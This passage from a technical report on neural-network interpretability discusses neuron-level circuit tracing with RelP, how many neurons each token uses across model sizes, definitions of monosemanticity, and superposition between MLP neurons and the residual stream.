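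Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits when the researchers scored nodes with integrated gradients. The difference disappeared when they used RelP instead. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the network on each prompt, including the attention patterns, and multiplies each activation by the gradient of the resulting linear model.

Gated neurons need one further correction. If a neuron's two factors are 3 and 2, its activation is their product, 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second, or 12 in total. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 6.

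With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's behaviour on the agreement task, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. The researchers selected the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each task and tested them on 40 other pairs, in the original model. Selecting neurons without a matching second prompt for each sentence gave similar results. This helps with tracing because well-matched pairs are hard to write for most real behaviour.

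The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. That is an average of 100 per neuron, far too many for a person to follow.

They also repeated a well-known Anthropic experiment on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

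Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could flip the top answer from the capital to the name of the state in a majority of 50 similar questions. However, as in the experiments on transcoder features, the researchers chose a multiplier for each group from a wide range, here −4 to 4. The 23 neurons are also less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

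### How many neurons does each token need?

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. In inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study published on 28 November, researchers tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons they needed rose:

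| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share falls because the total grows even faster. From the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, the number of neurons increases 36-fold.

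For tracing, the number of contributing neurons matters more than their share, since each one is a possible node. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had only 235 active features on an average token, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the two counts don't come from equally accurate accounts of a model. A trace of one behaviour can be far smaller than either count suggests, as with the 200 neurons for verb agreement. The larger count matters more for explaining everything a model does on a token.

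Inneratom-ai also questions how typical Goodfire's measurement was. Goodfire's test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B left untouched the one shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When the researchers ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% gave the same rise in loss.

The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router has already picked out for them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The researchers have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

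These results qualify the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't test whether a neuron has a single function. The researchers plan a separate labelling study of the 90% figure.

### What counts as one job?

Such a study will have to define what counts as one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use. A unit might fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

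Part of the dispute is over what counts as a neuron having a single role. The "John" neuron fails if its inputs must all be about one subject, but passes if its output must have one meaning. A neuron that covers "iy" and "do it yourself" has a single history but arguably two meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models, and defines them by their inputs, as neurons that respond to several distinct concepts.

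The causal criterion seems the most useful for tracing. A node with one role makes the same contribution to the computation whenever it is active, even if its inputs look odd. If a neuron has two roles, a tracer has to work out which one is relevant on each prompt. Related roles may be easier to describe, but the tracer still has to tell them apart. Confusing two closely related features, "elephant" and "animal", was enough to give a misleading graph.

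The choice of texts matters too. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. After Goodfire's tests appeared, testingthewaters (2026) argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a theory of a network should be judged by its predictions in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters proposed tests on gibberish, system prompts, unusual tokens that trigger strange behaviour, made-up patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. These are the cases where a safety researcher would most want a trace to be right, and where a neuron's rare second role could matter most.

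Image models give mixed evidence. Cammarata's results for the improved InceptionV1 contrast with those of *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which examined AlexNet, an older classifier. In AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that how much neurons mix signals depends on the architecture, but it also means that clean neurons are not a general property of neural networks.

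### Clean neurons in a narrow stream

A network whose neurons don't mix signals at all could still have a great deal of interference. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects roughly this in a typical transformer that uses most of its capacity, with features sharing overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

Linsefors gives four reasons to doubt that neurons mix signals as much as was thought. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worth the effort. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Finally, Bushnaq's parameter decomposition used fewer MLP subcomponents than the model has MLP neurons, which would be surprising if each neuron took part in many separate mechanisms. This last reason is suggestive, but the decomposition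 left out some of the model's ability, and its training favoured a small number of parts.

The largest Gemma 3 model has to compress its neurons' outputs, because its roughly 1.3 million neurons all write to a stream of 5,376 dimensions, nearly 250 for each dimension. Even the 286,000 neurons it needs on one token outnumber the dimensions by 53 to 1. A vector of 5,376 numbers can't preserve 286,000 independent values, so many neurons must either contribute to the same signals or interfere with one another. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact depends on many neurons with related meanings, which suggests that at least some of them contribute to the same signals.

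In the pentagon example, suppose five neurons in one layer each respond to exactly one feature, such as French, legal contracts or cooking, and write to a two-dimensional stream along the five directions. Five neurons in the next layer read along the same directions. Although no neuron in the first layer mixes features, the virtual weights between the layers are the same 25 as before, and 20 of them are still interference. A French recipe therefore activates the contract neuron in the second layer at 0.309, compared with 0.69 for a contract.

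An audit that ignored weak activations would miss the weak signals in that contract neuron. Goodfire found that strong activations account for most of a neuron's effect, so ignoring the weak ones is reasonable when describing a neuron's main job. But the weak signals remain in the weights, and an attacker could try to strengthen them.

The harmful weight from "IN" to "utions" is a case from a trained transformer in which both endpoints have exact meanings.

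Clean neurons would nevertheless solve some of the problems that learned features create. A trace made of neurons needs no error terms for the MLP layers, because the neurons reproduce each layer exactly. It also involves no sparsity penalty, which can add features the network lacks or encourage shortcuts past some of its steps. Researchers studying the same model also start with the same neurons, whereas results from transcoder features can depend heavily on which transcoder they chose.

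Patching single neurons would also become more informative. Cases like the example in which two neurons held A + B and A − B would be rare, so changing one neuron would usually change only one signal. Redundancy would still be a problem, because changing one neuron has little effect if many others support the same fact.

A global circuit is still difficult to trace, partly because gated neurons don't have a single virtual weight between them. An earlier neuron can affect a later one through the direction g, through u, or through both. If it only increases the reading along g, the later neuron's activation becomes more positive when u · x is positive and more negative when u · x is negative. The effect of the same connection therefore depends on what the rest of the network has written to the residual stream. A transcoder feature with one read direction avoids this problem, but the transcoder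 only approximates the layer it replaces.

All of these neuron results also concern MLP layers. RelP holds attention patterns fixed, as the original attribution graphs did, so a trace from "Texas" neurons to "say Austin" neurons doesn't show why an attention head attended to the right word.
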